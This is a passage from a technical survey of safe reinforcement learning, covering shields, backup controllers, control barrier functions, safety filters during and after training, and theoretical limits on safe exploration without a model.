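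A short simulation has a similar effect. If the shield simulates only one second ahead, a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² can lose at most 4 m/s. A vehicle travelling faster than that is still moving when the simulation ends, so the test rejects its speed even if the wall is a kilometre away.

When Bastani and colleagues removed the recovery policy in their cart-pole experiments, the cart could not leave the invariant set and made no progress. Allowing 25 steps for recovery greatly improved its performance, but increasing the limit from 75 to 100 made little difference. Li and Bastani compared two backup controllers for the same cart, one based on the full equations of motion and the other on a linear approximation. The linear controller could recover the pole from fewer combinations of angle and speed, so the shield intervened more often. Both versions were safe, but the cart performed worse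 with the linear controller.

A backup controller can also leave the agent safe but stuck. In about half the runs of a bicycle task, the shield of Bastani and colleagues stopped the bicycle and it made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), addresses this problem by planning the recovery with the task in mind. The test of the learned policy's action stays the same. If the action fails, a planner looks for a sequence of n actions that maximizes

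R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q is the agent's own estimate of the reward to be had after the plan ends. Every state in the plan must be recoverable with the original backup controller. The shield executes the first action of the plan and then starts again. If the planner finds nothing, the backup controller acts as before. A vehicle can therefore steer around an obstacle, provided that at every point of the manoeuvre it could still brake in time.

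Banerjee and colleagues tested the method during training on tasks with moving obstacles, using a planner with a five-step horizon. Their shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode, compared with 124.1 for ordinary model predictive shielding. In one task, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls. The ordinary shield pushed the agent back out of the opening each time it intervened, and by the end of training most agents still could not get past the first wall. The average return was −0.9 with the ordinary shield and 13.0 with the planner.

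The planner needs an exact, deterministic model that includes how the obstacles move, and it took about 0.4 seconds per step. It also chooses only among states from which the original backup controller can recover. If that controller brakes too weakly to allow a fast pass through a gap, the planner cannot choose that pass.

### Correcting an action gradually

Model predictive shielding executes either the learned policy's action or the backup controller's, with nothing in between. Backup control barrier functions use the same simulated recovery to find the smallest sufficient correction. They apply to systems whose equations of motion have the form

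dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

with f and g known. Let h(x) be the smallest safety margin along the backup controller's simulated path from x, including the margin by which the path ends inside the invariant set. The state is recoverable if h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then chooses the permitted control input closest to the agent's proposal for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it must do so. A solution always exists, because the backup controller's own action satisfies the condition.

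For the vehicle, the margin is the distance left after braking to a halt, h = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed. If the vehicle currently brakes at rate b, the margin shrinks at a rate of v(1 − b/4), so the filter requires

b ≥ 4(1 − αh/v).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 8 m/s, the vehicle doesn't have to brake when it is 16 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it must brake at 2 m/s² at 12 metres, 3.5 m/s² at 9 metres, and the full 4 m/s² at 8 metres. This correction is smoother than a switch to full braking, but it begins earlier.

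This filter also restricts the agent to states from which its backup controller can recover. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that hand-designed linear controllers typically recover from only a small part of the states that could be made safe. One remedy, used by Rabiee and Safari (2025) in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, is to add a neural network to a set of hand-designed controllers and train it as a better backup while they keep the agent safe. The filter counts a state as recoverable if at least one controller in the set can bring the system back from it. An untrained network may recover from almost no states, but this does no harm because the hand-designed controllers still work and the filter simulates the network's recoveries before relying on them. As the network improves, the agent can explore further.

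They tested this on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. Two hand-designed controllers could hold it near the upright position and near the horizontal. The task rewarded the agent for keeping the pendulum at 0.8 radians, about halfway between, but this state was outside the region from which either controller could recover. After 100 episodes, the learned backup controller had extended the region to include it. An agent without a filter violated the safety limits repeatedly during training. With the filter, there were no violations, whether it used only the two fixed controllers or also the learned one, and adding the learned one increased rewards. However, a pendulum has only two state variables, and the filter used its exact equations.

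Yun and colleagues applied a related method to systems with up to ten state variables. They first train a backup controller to reach a small invariant set quickly and safely, then train the task policy with the safety filter built into it. The method also requires known, deterministic dynamics. In their tests, which included an acrobatic manoeuvre by a simulated quadrotor, the resulting policies were always safe and outperformed all the alternatives they tried.

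A filter can also permit more actions if the set that the recovery has to reach is enlarged. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) describes a filter that stores regions around earlier recovery paths after verifying that the backup controller leads from each region to the original invariant set. A new simulation can then stop as soon as it reaches a stored region. With known dynamics, this let a simulated quadrotor complete its task safely with a shorter prediction horizon than the standard method required.

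## Correcting a finished policy and correcting a learning one

The shields and backup controllers described so far work regardless of which actions the agent proposes, so designers can attach one to a finished policy or to an agent that is still learning. They can also use a shield during training and remove it afterwards. This choice determines whether the shield prevents failures during training, after training, or both. It also affects what the agent learns, because a shield changes the consequences of the agent's actions and the agent learns from those consequences.

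### Three arrangements on one drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained agents to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure eight in five seconds. A safety filter enforced limits on position, speed and tilt. At each step it planned 20 steps ahead, looking for a safe sequence of commands whose first command was as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. It planned with the quadrotor's equations of motion and a bound on their error. The highest possible return was 250.

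The researchers trained some agents with the filter and others without it, then tested both groups with and without it. Their results therefore cover all three arrangements, as well as an agent that never had a filter:

| Filter in use | Training steps that broke a limit | Return in the test | Violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.8% | 222 | Yes |
| Only after training | 82.8% | 200 | None |
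| Only during training | 0.22% | 31 | Yes |
| Throughout | 0.22% | 214 | None |

Adding the filter after training prevented every violation in the test, but the agent had already broken a limit on more than four-fifths of its training steps. Its return also fell from 222 to 200. Some loss was unavoidable because the limits lay slightly inside the figure eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. But the agent also kept steering into limits it had not trained with, and the filter's repeated corrections made its motion jerky, which engineers call "chattering". By the researchers' measure, this agent's commands changed about twice as abruptly as those of the agent trained with the filter.

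With the filter on during training, violations almost disappeared. A few remained because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could not otherwise find a solution. But once they removed the filter, the agent could barely follow the path, because it had learned to fly with the filter keeping the drone within those limits.

Keeping the filter on throughout gave the higher return of the two arrangements that were safe in the test. The filter was not the only cause, since these agents also received a penalty for each correction and started every episode from a state that the filter had checked. An agent trained without the filter but with a small penalty for violations reached a return of 210 once the filter was added, so the advantage in final performance was small. The difference in safety during training was much larger, because that agent still broke a limit on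 67% of its training steps.

Training with the filter took about five times as much computation per step, but the agent trained with neither filter nor penalty needed 2.5 times as many interactions to pass a return of 200.

The researchers also trained policies in a simulator with noise and randomly varied dynamics, then tested them on a real quadrotor. With the filter on during the flight, the policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, while the policy trained without it scored 264. During training, the filter reduced violations from 47.7% of steps to 6.3%. This was much less protection than in the first experiment, though all the training violations happened in the simulator.

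### Which action should the agent learn from?

Suppose an agent is driving towards a wall and proposes to accelerate. The shield brakes instead, and the car stops safely. A learning algorithm normally records the state, the action, the reward and the next state, but here it could record either the proposed acceleration or the braking as the action.

Suppose the shield brakes when the agent proposes to accelerate. If the learning algorithm records the proposed action, the agent learns that accelerating here leads to a safe stop, which is true while the shield is in place. But accelerating and braking now have the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer braking and may crash if someone removes the shield. If the algorithm records the executed action, the agent learns what braking does, which remains true without the shield, but it learns nothing about accelerating. If it had overestimated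 the value of accelerating, that estimate stays too high, and the agent may keep proposing to accelerate.

The learning algorithm may determine whether to record the proposed action or the executed one after a correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's choices, must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can record either. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares four options: recording the proposed action, recording it with a penalty, recording the executed action, and recording both the penalized proposed action and the executed action.

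When actions are continuous quantities such as braking force, many filters use projection. Like backup control barrier functions, they replace an unsafe action u in state x with the closest safe action, written Φ(x, u).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with such a filter. Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent sees only the results of its proposed actions, or build it into the policy as a final layer, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how changing a proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases.

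Both versions suffer from a problem called action aliasing. The vehicle in the previous section had to brake at 3.5 m/s² or more, so proposals to brake at 0, 1 or 3 m/s² all become 3.5. They therefore lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic, which estimates the value of actions, learns that these proposals are equally good, so the policy gets no signal that 3 is closer to a safe action than 0.

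When the filter is part of the policy, the information disappears in the calculation itself. To update a policy parameter θ, the algorithm multiplies three derivatives:

(change in value per change in executed action) × dΦ/du × du/dθ.

Here Φ(u) = max(u, 3.5), so dΦ/du and the whole product are zero for every proposal below 3.5. With several controls, the algorithm loses only the part of the signal that points straight towards or away from the safe set.

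When the filter is part of the environment, an imperfect critic can help because its estimates may still slope in a useful direction where the true values are flat, whereas the zero derivative in the policy version is always there. This matches what Markgraf and colleagues found with TD3, an algorithm whose policies choose a single action in each state. Building the filter into the policy gave clearly worse results in three of four tasks, including a quadrotor task where the average return was −66, compared with −49 when the filter was part of the environment. With A2C, an algorithm that samples actions from a learned distribution and whose critic scores only states, the two versions produced identical updates.

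### Penalizing corrections

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

r − w‖u − Φ(x, u)‖²,

where r is the reward and w sets the weight of the penalty. A proposal to brake at 3 m/s² now scores better than a proposal to brake at 1 m/s², and the agent can learn to propose 3.5 itself.

In a pendulum task, A2C without a penalty produced a policy that needed 170 corrections on average and had a return of −177. A penalty with w = 0.5 reduced the corrections to fewer than one and raised the return to −25, but with w = 2 the return fell to −156. On the same task, TD3 did best without a penalty, with a return of −12, and dropped to −45 with w = 2.

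A policy can need fewer corrections and still perform worse. In a task of heating a building and managing its battery, TD3 with w = 1 learned to need no corrections, but its return fell from −16 to −23. An agent penalized for every correction may keep further from the limits than the task requires.

For filters built into the policy, Markgraf and colleagues added a second critic that predicts future penalties from the proposed action. They also tested a simpler method that penalizes only the current correction. With TD3, at least one of these methods always matched or outperformed using penalties with the filter treated as part of the environment, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Treating the filter as part of the environment is therefore a reasonable starting point, and designers have to find the right penalty by experiment.

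### A proof that safety need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield that stays on throughout does not prevent the agent from learning the best safe policy, though an imperfect one might.

Let Ω* be the viability kernel, the largest safe set. In a state s inside this set, an action is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω*. A filter φ is perfect if, for every state in Ω*,

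φ(s, a) is safe for every proposed action a, and

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The first condition makes the filter safe, and the second makes it as permissive as possible. Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment, which gives a new MDP with

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

Their theorem makes three claims about an agent that trains in this filtered environment:

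1. The agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided that its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any completely safe policy could achieve in the original one.

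The first claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary MDP. For the third, consider which actions the filter can execute. Every safe action is available, because the agent can propose it and the filter will leave it alone. No unsafe action is available. Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action:

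max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. Since the two sides are equal in every state, the best achievable return is also the same. A perfect filter can therefore replace an unsafe action with any safe one, even an unhelpful one. An agent that learns to propose good safe actions will not need the replacement.

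The theorem requires every training episode to start in Ω*, the rewards to be bounded, and both the rewards and the environment's dynamics to stay the same over time. It also has technical conditions, including that Ω* is not empty. If a gust can always push the drone into a building, Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply.

Above all, Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists and does not change. Their proof does not provide a way to build one, which requires knowing exactly which actions could lead out of Ω*. Most of the filters in the previous section are not perfect even with a perfect model, because they block actions from which their particular backup controller could not recover. If such a filter stays fixed and safe, the agent can still learn the best policy the filter permits, but that policy may be worse than the best safe one.

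The theorem also concerns only the eventual result, not how long learning takes or whether a particular neural network will find the best policy. On the pendulum, for example, the A2C agent did not find a good policy when it used the projection filter without a penalty, even though runs with a small penalty showed that the filter left one available.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle. In both, it had to avoid hitting the surrounding wall. They first trained a fallback policy to avoid failures, along with a network that estimated how safe each state was, and used these to build two filters. The value-based filter relied on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter worked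 like model predictive shielding, giving the fallback policy up to 100 simulated steps to bring the car to a near stop.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task across five training runs. The value-based filter allowed some violations because the network's estimates contained errors, but fewer than either unfiltered method. One unfiltered method ended the episode after a violation, and the other, constrained policy optimization, limited the expected cost of violations.

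Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and earned a higher return. Driving fast around the circle often led to a collision with the wall, and the filter kept the agent from spending its training on such attempts. In the other task, where the shortest route was often clear, the filter had less effect on learning speed.

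These results support the theorem, but the filters were only approximations of a perfect one. Preparing them included training the fallback policy for 2 million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 for the agent in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task. The violation counts cover only the second stage, so they exclude any crashes while the fallback policy was learning. The rollout-based filter also used a simulator to test each action. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a task safely once a good filter is available, but not that the whole process was free of failures.

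### Adding the shield late

The theorem applies to an agent that trains with the same filter it will have when deployed. Brorholt and colleagues measured the effect of adding a shield only after training, using a simulated car that had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. They trained one agent with a shield and another with a penalty for violations instead, then added the shield to the second. The average cost, which the agents were trying to minimize, was 6,912 for the first agent and 11,371 for the second. The shield overrode the second agent 13.5 times on average.

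That shield picked its replacement at random from the safe actions. When the researchers instead chose replacements to minimize cost, the cost fell only to 10,768, and the average number of overrides rose to 17.4. Most of the loss came from the policy, which had learned to drive in a way that the shield did not permit.

The choice of replacement action can matter a great deal when the agent has stopped learning. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent in a small grid world and then placed obstacles across its usual route. Without a shield, the agent crashed into them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it halted in front of the obstacles and stayed there forever, because a finished policy of this kind always proposes the same move in the same state. In a second grid world, a gate on the route was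 closed until the third time step. With the same shield, the agent waited and then went through, which happened to be the fastest solution.

Jin and colleagues instead let the agent practice with the shield in simulation before it acts. They use Dyna-Q, which adds a learned model of the environment to Q-learning. When the policy's next few steps are not all provably safe, the new shield makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for nearby states. It updates the copy by simulating moves in the model with unsafe actions replaced, and the agent uses the updated values to choose its next action. Looking one step ahead was enough to get around the obstacles, and routes in both grids were on average about 6% longer than the best possible. Looking two steps ahead shortened them slightly but took more computing. The researchers expect the method to find the best route only if the model is complete,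 the obstacles do not move and the shield looks far enough ahead.

Jin and colleagues trained their agent without a shield, so it learned about collisions from a 50-point penalty for each one. A shield added after training, like theirs, can still protect a robot whose surroundings differ from those in the simulator where it learned.

### Taking the shield away

Designers may want to remove a shield after training if it is slow or blocks too many safe actions. In the drone experiment of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, how well the agent performed without the filter depended on the weight of the penalty for corrections. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the return without the filter was 11 and 31. With a weight of 10, it was 211, the same as with the filter. Higher weights also led to fewer violations without the filter, but even agents trained with a weight of 10 still broke limits.

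In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues tested removing the shield in six grid worlds where the agent could observe only part of its situation. They computed pre-shields from the transition graph. Over 5,000 training episodes, an agent without a shield failed in 3,153 on average, while an agent that kept its shield never failed.

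When Carr and colleagues abruptly switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, the agent failed in 1,867 of the remaining 4,000 (47%), compared with a failure rate of 63% for the agent that never had a shield. While the shield was on, the agent could not take forbidden actions, so it had no experience of their consequences.

Removing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it abruptly. After the first 1,000 episodes, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from 1 to 0. This let the agent experience the penalties for dangerous actions while the shield still blocked most of those actions. The agent failed 27 times during training and 5 times afterwards, while the agent that lost its shield abruptly failed 502 times after training.

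The early protection also helped the agent find rewards. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. However, a shield does not guide the agent toward the goal. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, random moves succeeded about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one.

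Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too strict and a failure would be unfortunate but not critical. Even with the gradual method, the agent learns about danger through some failures, so the method is no use if the first failure destroys the machine.

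## What cannot be guaranteed without a model

A shield can work exactly as designed and still let the agent crash if the shield's model is wrong. In the earlier example of the vehicle in front of the wall, the shield assumes that the backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². It therefore calculates that stopping from 8 m/s takes 8 metres, and accepts that speed 9 metres from the wall. If the brakes are worn and slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², stopping takes 8²/(2 × 3), or about 10.7 metres. The vehicle then hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s, even if the backup controller brakes for the full 9 metres.

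The proof that every recoverable state leads to another recoverable state assumes that the real vehicle follows the simulated path, so it does not apply here. The shield could detect the error by measuring the deceleration, but by then the vehicle would already be in a doomed state.

Designers can guard against this by using the worst plausible value instead of their best estimate. If they know that the deceleration is between 3 and 5 m/s², a shield that assumes 3 allows 8 m/s only at 10.7 metres or more, and the vehicle always stops in time. As with a weak backup controller, this restricts the vehicle more. At 9 metres, the highest permitted speed falls from 8.5 to 7.3 m/s, although a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² could safely do 9.5. With no lower bound on the deceleration, the shield has to allow for brakes that don't work at all, so it can't let the vehicle move.

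*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls this kind of partial knowledge an uncertain model, which lists the next states that might follow each action. Like the abstraction of the water tank, it supports a guarantee if it covers everything that can happen. A list that omits the true outcome can still be harmless if it is pessimistic enough. For example, if a vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², assuming a range of 1 to 2 m/s² keeps it safe, whereas assuming 4 to 5 m/s² leads to a crash.

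### The circle of data and safety

Designers can narrow the range by collecting data. One hard stop on an empty airfield would show that the brakes provide only 3 m/s² of deceleration. This test is safe only because the designers already know that the airfield is empty and long enough. In general, a shield needs data about what leads to failure, and an agent needs a shield to collect those data safely. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration "almost impossible" in a completely unknown environment.

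Much of the theory of exploration avoids this circle by assuming that the agent can undo any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the usual guarantees require an ergodic environment, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. An algorithm can then explore just by favouring states the agent has rarely visited. But most physical machines would break before they had explored much this way, and after a failure such as a helicopter crash, the agent cannot return to its starting state.

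*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in a difficult enough environment, an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated if it explores enough to eventually become optimal in any environment. The theorem does not cover agents that aim for less, and the paper also constructs an agent with a weaker performance guarantee whose exploration another agent oversees.

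### Two worlds that look alike

A better learning algorithm cannot guarantee safety without prior knowledge of which actions are safe. Suppose a robot has to press one of two buttons. In World A, the left button destroys the robot and the right one is harmless. In World B, it is the other way round. Everything the robot can observe beforehand is the same in both worlds, so it cannot tell which button is safe.

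Let p be the probability that the robot presses the left button. Because its observations are the same, p is the same in both worlds, so

chance of failure in World A = p,

chance of failure in World B = 1 − p.

These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. This holds for any algorithm and any amount of computing power. If there are ten buttons and only one is harmless, there is always a world in which the robot fails with a probability of at least 90%.

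In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

If the robot may also press neither button, it can stay safe in both worlds. But doing nothing produces the same observations in both, so the robot never learns which button is harmless. Liaw and Plaut (2026) prove a theorem about this dilemma in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each of T rounds, their agent sees a new situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in familiar situations and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

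Suppose every situation the agent meets is at distance T from the familiar ones, where T is also the number of rounds. From what the agent knows, committing could always earn 1, or it could always earn 1 − LT. If L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing once in the second case loses 999, while never committing in the first case forgoes 1,000. Whatever the agent does, its expected loss in at least one of the two cases grows in proportion to T.

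The theorem depends on the situations being this unfamiliar. If they come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that a cautious agent's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. That agent commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, where it can tolerate a mistake. It may still make mistakes there, so this approach does not suit a machine that a single mistake would destroy.

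The button argument also concerns the worst case. If designers know that 99% of robots are in World A, pressing the right button fails only 1% of the time on average. But that knowledge is already part of a model, and the robots in World B still fail.

### A limit that depends on the setting

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) prove a similar limit in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*. Their systems have the same form as in backup control barrier functions, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, but only g is known. An example is a boat at the edge of a safe area, with a motor whose effect is known and an unknown current. If the controller has observed only the boat's position, then whatever thrust it chooses, some possible current would carry the boat out.

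For the proof, let φ(x) be a smooth function that is positive inside the safe area and zero at its edge, with a slope ∇φ(x₀) that is not zero at the boat's position x₀. Once the controller has chosen its first action u₀, the unknown f could turn out to satisfy f(x₀) = −∇φ(x₀) − g(x₀)u₀. Then

dφ/dt = ∇φ(x₀) · (f(x₀) + g(x₀)u₀) = −‖∇φ(x₀)‖² < 0,

and the boat leaves the safe area immediately.

But this limit disappears if the controller has also observed the boat's motion, even for an arbitrarily short time. The boat's velocity shows the combined effect of the current and the latest thrust. To correct its course, the controller then needs to know only which way a change in thrust pushes the boat and roughly how hard. Ray and colleagues prove that this is enough to keep a system safe from then on. In one simulation, an unstable system started at 0.1999 and had to stay between −0.2 and 0.2.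 Their controller kept it within that range, while the comparison methods needed more data before they acted safely.

The positive result assumes continuous time, measurements without noise, and controls that can push the state in every direction as hard as necessary. The vehicle in front of the wall does not meet the last condition, because its brakes have limited force and affect its position only through its speed. Ray and colleagues also tested their method during reinforcement learning, on a simulated vehicle with four state variables and a single steering input. They saw no violations, but their proof does not cover this vehicle, because one input cannot push four variables in every direction.

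### What can stand in for a model

Since the two worlds look the same to the agent, it needs other knowledge to act safely. Liaw and Plaut sort earlier theoretical work by the kind of knowledge provided. Some methods give the agent the exact safety constraint, which removes the problem. Others give it a safe fallback or someone to ask.

A safe fallback policy is useful for learning if it has some slack. Suppose the expected cost per episode may be at most 0.10, the known policy has an expected cost of 0.02, and no episode can cost more than 1. The agent can then use an untested policy in a fraction q of episodes as long as

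0.02(1 − q) + 1 × q ≤ 0.10,

which allows q to be about 8%. This keeps the average within its limit even if every untested episode ends in a crash. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that such methods also require periodic resets and a way to observe the costs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the known policy differently, switching to it during an episode when the agent's learned model becomes too uncertain about what will happen next.

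Asking a mentor for help solves the problem with the buttons if the mentor knows which one is harmless. But an agent that asks at every step never becomes independent, so it needs a way to decide when to ask. Plaut and colleagues let it ask when the current state is unlike any it has asked about before, and assume that what the mentor did in one state is a good guide to similar states. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests become increasingly rare, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

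This result concerns the long run, so a mistake that ruins all later rewards must become less likely as the time horizon grows, but its probability need not be zero. Progress can also be extremely slow when a state has many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving constants aside, reducing the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten.

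Reversibility can replace a list of failure states. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) accept an action only if a planner can find a way back from the resulting state to the previous one. They assume that an agent can never leave an unsafe state, so any state with a way back to safety must be safe. In a test with obstacles, the planner never classified an unsafe state as safe. With a strict definition of returning, its classifications differed from the true safety rule 264,064 times in up to 3 million checks, mostly near obstacles. A looser definition reduced the number of differences to 27,974.

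The planner searches for the way back in a simulator, so the method still requires a model of how the robot moves. Treating an action as safe whenever the robot can return also overlooks many kinds of harm. A robot that has knocked someone over can usually drive back to where it was, so the test would accept that action unless the state also included the injury.

### Returning home when the map is uncertain

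Moldovan and Abbeel also define safety by the ability to return, but they work with a belief, which assigns probabilities to possible environments. A policy is safe at level δ if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, a single return plan would get it home with probability at least δ.

The plan must be the same for every possible environment. Suppose a rover is deciding whether to enter a valley with a northern and a southern exit. Only one exit is passable, each is equally likely to be the passable one, and trying the wrong one traps the rover. A way back exists in either case, but the rover has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

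Averaging the possible environments into one model can also understate the risk. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the chance of ten failures in a row is one half.

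Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They use a stricter condition that a computer can check, but it rejects some safe policies. In a simulation based on the terrain of a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, a rover that ignored safety soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that rover, one with a safety level of 0.98 reduced the uncertainty of its map more than twice as much, and one with a level of 0.70 about eleven times as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 level to the average model instead did as badly as the one that ignored safety.

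An agent can also sometimes learn about a danger without encountering it. The rover started with satellite data and could measure terrain from a distance, so it could learn about a crater without driving into it.

### Growing a safe region

An agent that cannot see danger from a distance can still learn about places it has not visited if nearby places are alike. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, an algorithm that uses this idea. GoOSE needs a starting region known to be safe, because otherwise the agent may fail at its first step. It also needs a safety function q that is at least zero in safe states and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

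If l(z) is a lower bound on the safety function at a measured point z, and d(x, z) is the distance to a new point x, the new point is safe if

l(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0.

Suppose a rover must avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees. It measures a slope of 15 degrees with an error of up to 2 degrees, so its margin is at least 8 degrees. If the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, everywhere within 4 metres is safe. The rover can drive to the edge of this area, measure again and extend it. Where it measures a slope of 23 degrees, it has no guaranteed margin left, so it cannot extend the area from that point.

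GoOSE adds a point to its safe set only if the agent can reach it and return from it through points already classified as safe, because the only way out of a gently sloping area may be over a steep slope. It also keeps a second, optimistic set of points that might turn out to be safe, and takes measurements only when they help determine whether the agent can reach its goal. On maps of Mars, GoOSE found a first route with 30% as many measurements as an earlier method that tried to explore the whole safe area.

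Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never makes an unsafe decision and can learn about the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires L to be known. They acknowledge that L is hard to estimate in practice, and their experiments instead relied directly on the uncertainty estimates of a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. The experiments therefore do not test the guarantee.

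*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is much faster to update. The algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, without a violation. Its error bound is a noise term plus Lλ, where L is the maximum rate of change of the measured quantity and λ is the radius of the averaging. More measurements shrink only the noise term. If the slope changes by up to 2 degrees per metre and λ is 1 metre, 2 degrees of uncertainty remain however often the rover measures.

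Both algorithms use a model of the agent's motion that specifies where each move leads, so they have to learn only which places are dangerous. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), by Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, allows moves with random outcomes, but it assumes that the probabilities are known and that the robot starts in a region where it can always stay safe.

### Where safe exploration stops

Yang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent knows the failure states but not exactly where its actions lead. Their "feasible zone" resembles a shield's winning region but consists of state-action pairs. The agent can stay in this zone, and so avoid failure, under every outcome the uncertain model allows.

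Their method repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current uncertain model.
2. Try every action in that zone, record where it leads, and use the results to rule out possible outcomes elsewhere.

Each round can only shrink the list of possible outcomes and enlarge the zone. If neither changes any more, exploration has reached what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. The agent has learned everything it can from inside the zone, but not enough to justify leaving it.

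The second step works only if data from inside the zone provide information about actions outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless the new model rules out some outcome of an action outside the zone. They therefore assume that the dynamics are smooth, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results, with differences limited by a constant L.

Suppose failure begins beyond position 13, and the starting model predicts that an untried action leads somewhere between 5 and 15. The agent has already tried an action at distance 1 from the new one and reached position 10. If L is 2, the new action's result can differ from that by at most 2, so it must lie between 8 and 12. If those positions are already in the zone, the agent can try the action. If L is 4, the range is 6 to 14, which extends past 13, so the action remains forbidden. Unless other data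 narrow the range, exploration stops there, even if the action would have led to position 11.

The final zone may thus be smaller than the truly safe one. In simulations with no violations, it covered 95.78% of the truly safe zone for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but about 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum's lower coverage may be partly due to the algorithm, which approximates the second step because no efficient exact method is known.

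In a simple system with position and speed, exploration can fail suddenly. The zone grew to 100% with L at its true value of 1.73 or at 1.90, but stopped at about 1% with L at 2.00. Starting knowledge mattered just as much. The agent knew the exact dynamics in a small area around the resting point, and halving the radius of this area from 2 to 1 reduced the final zone from 100% to 0.44%.

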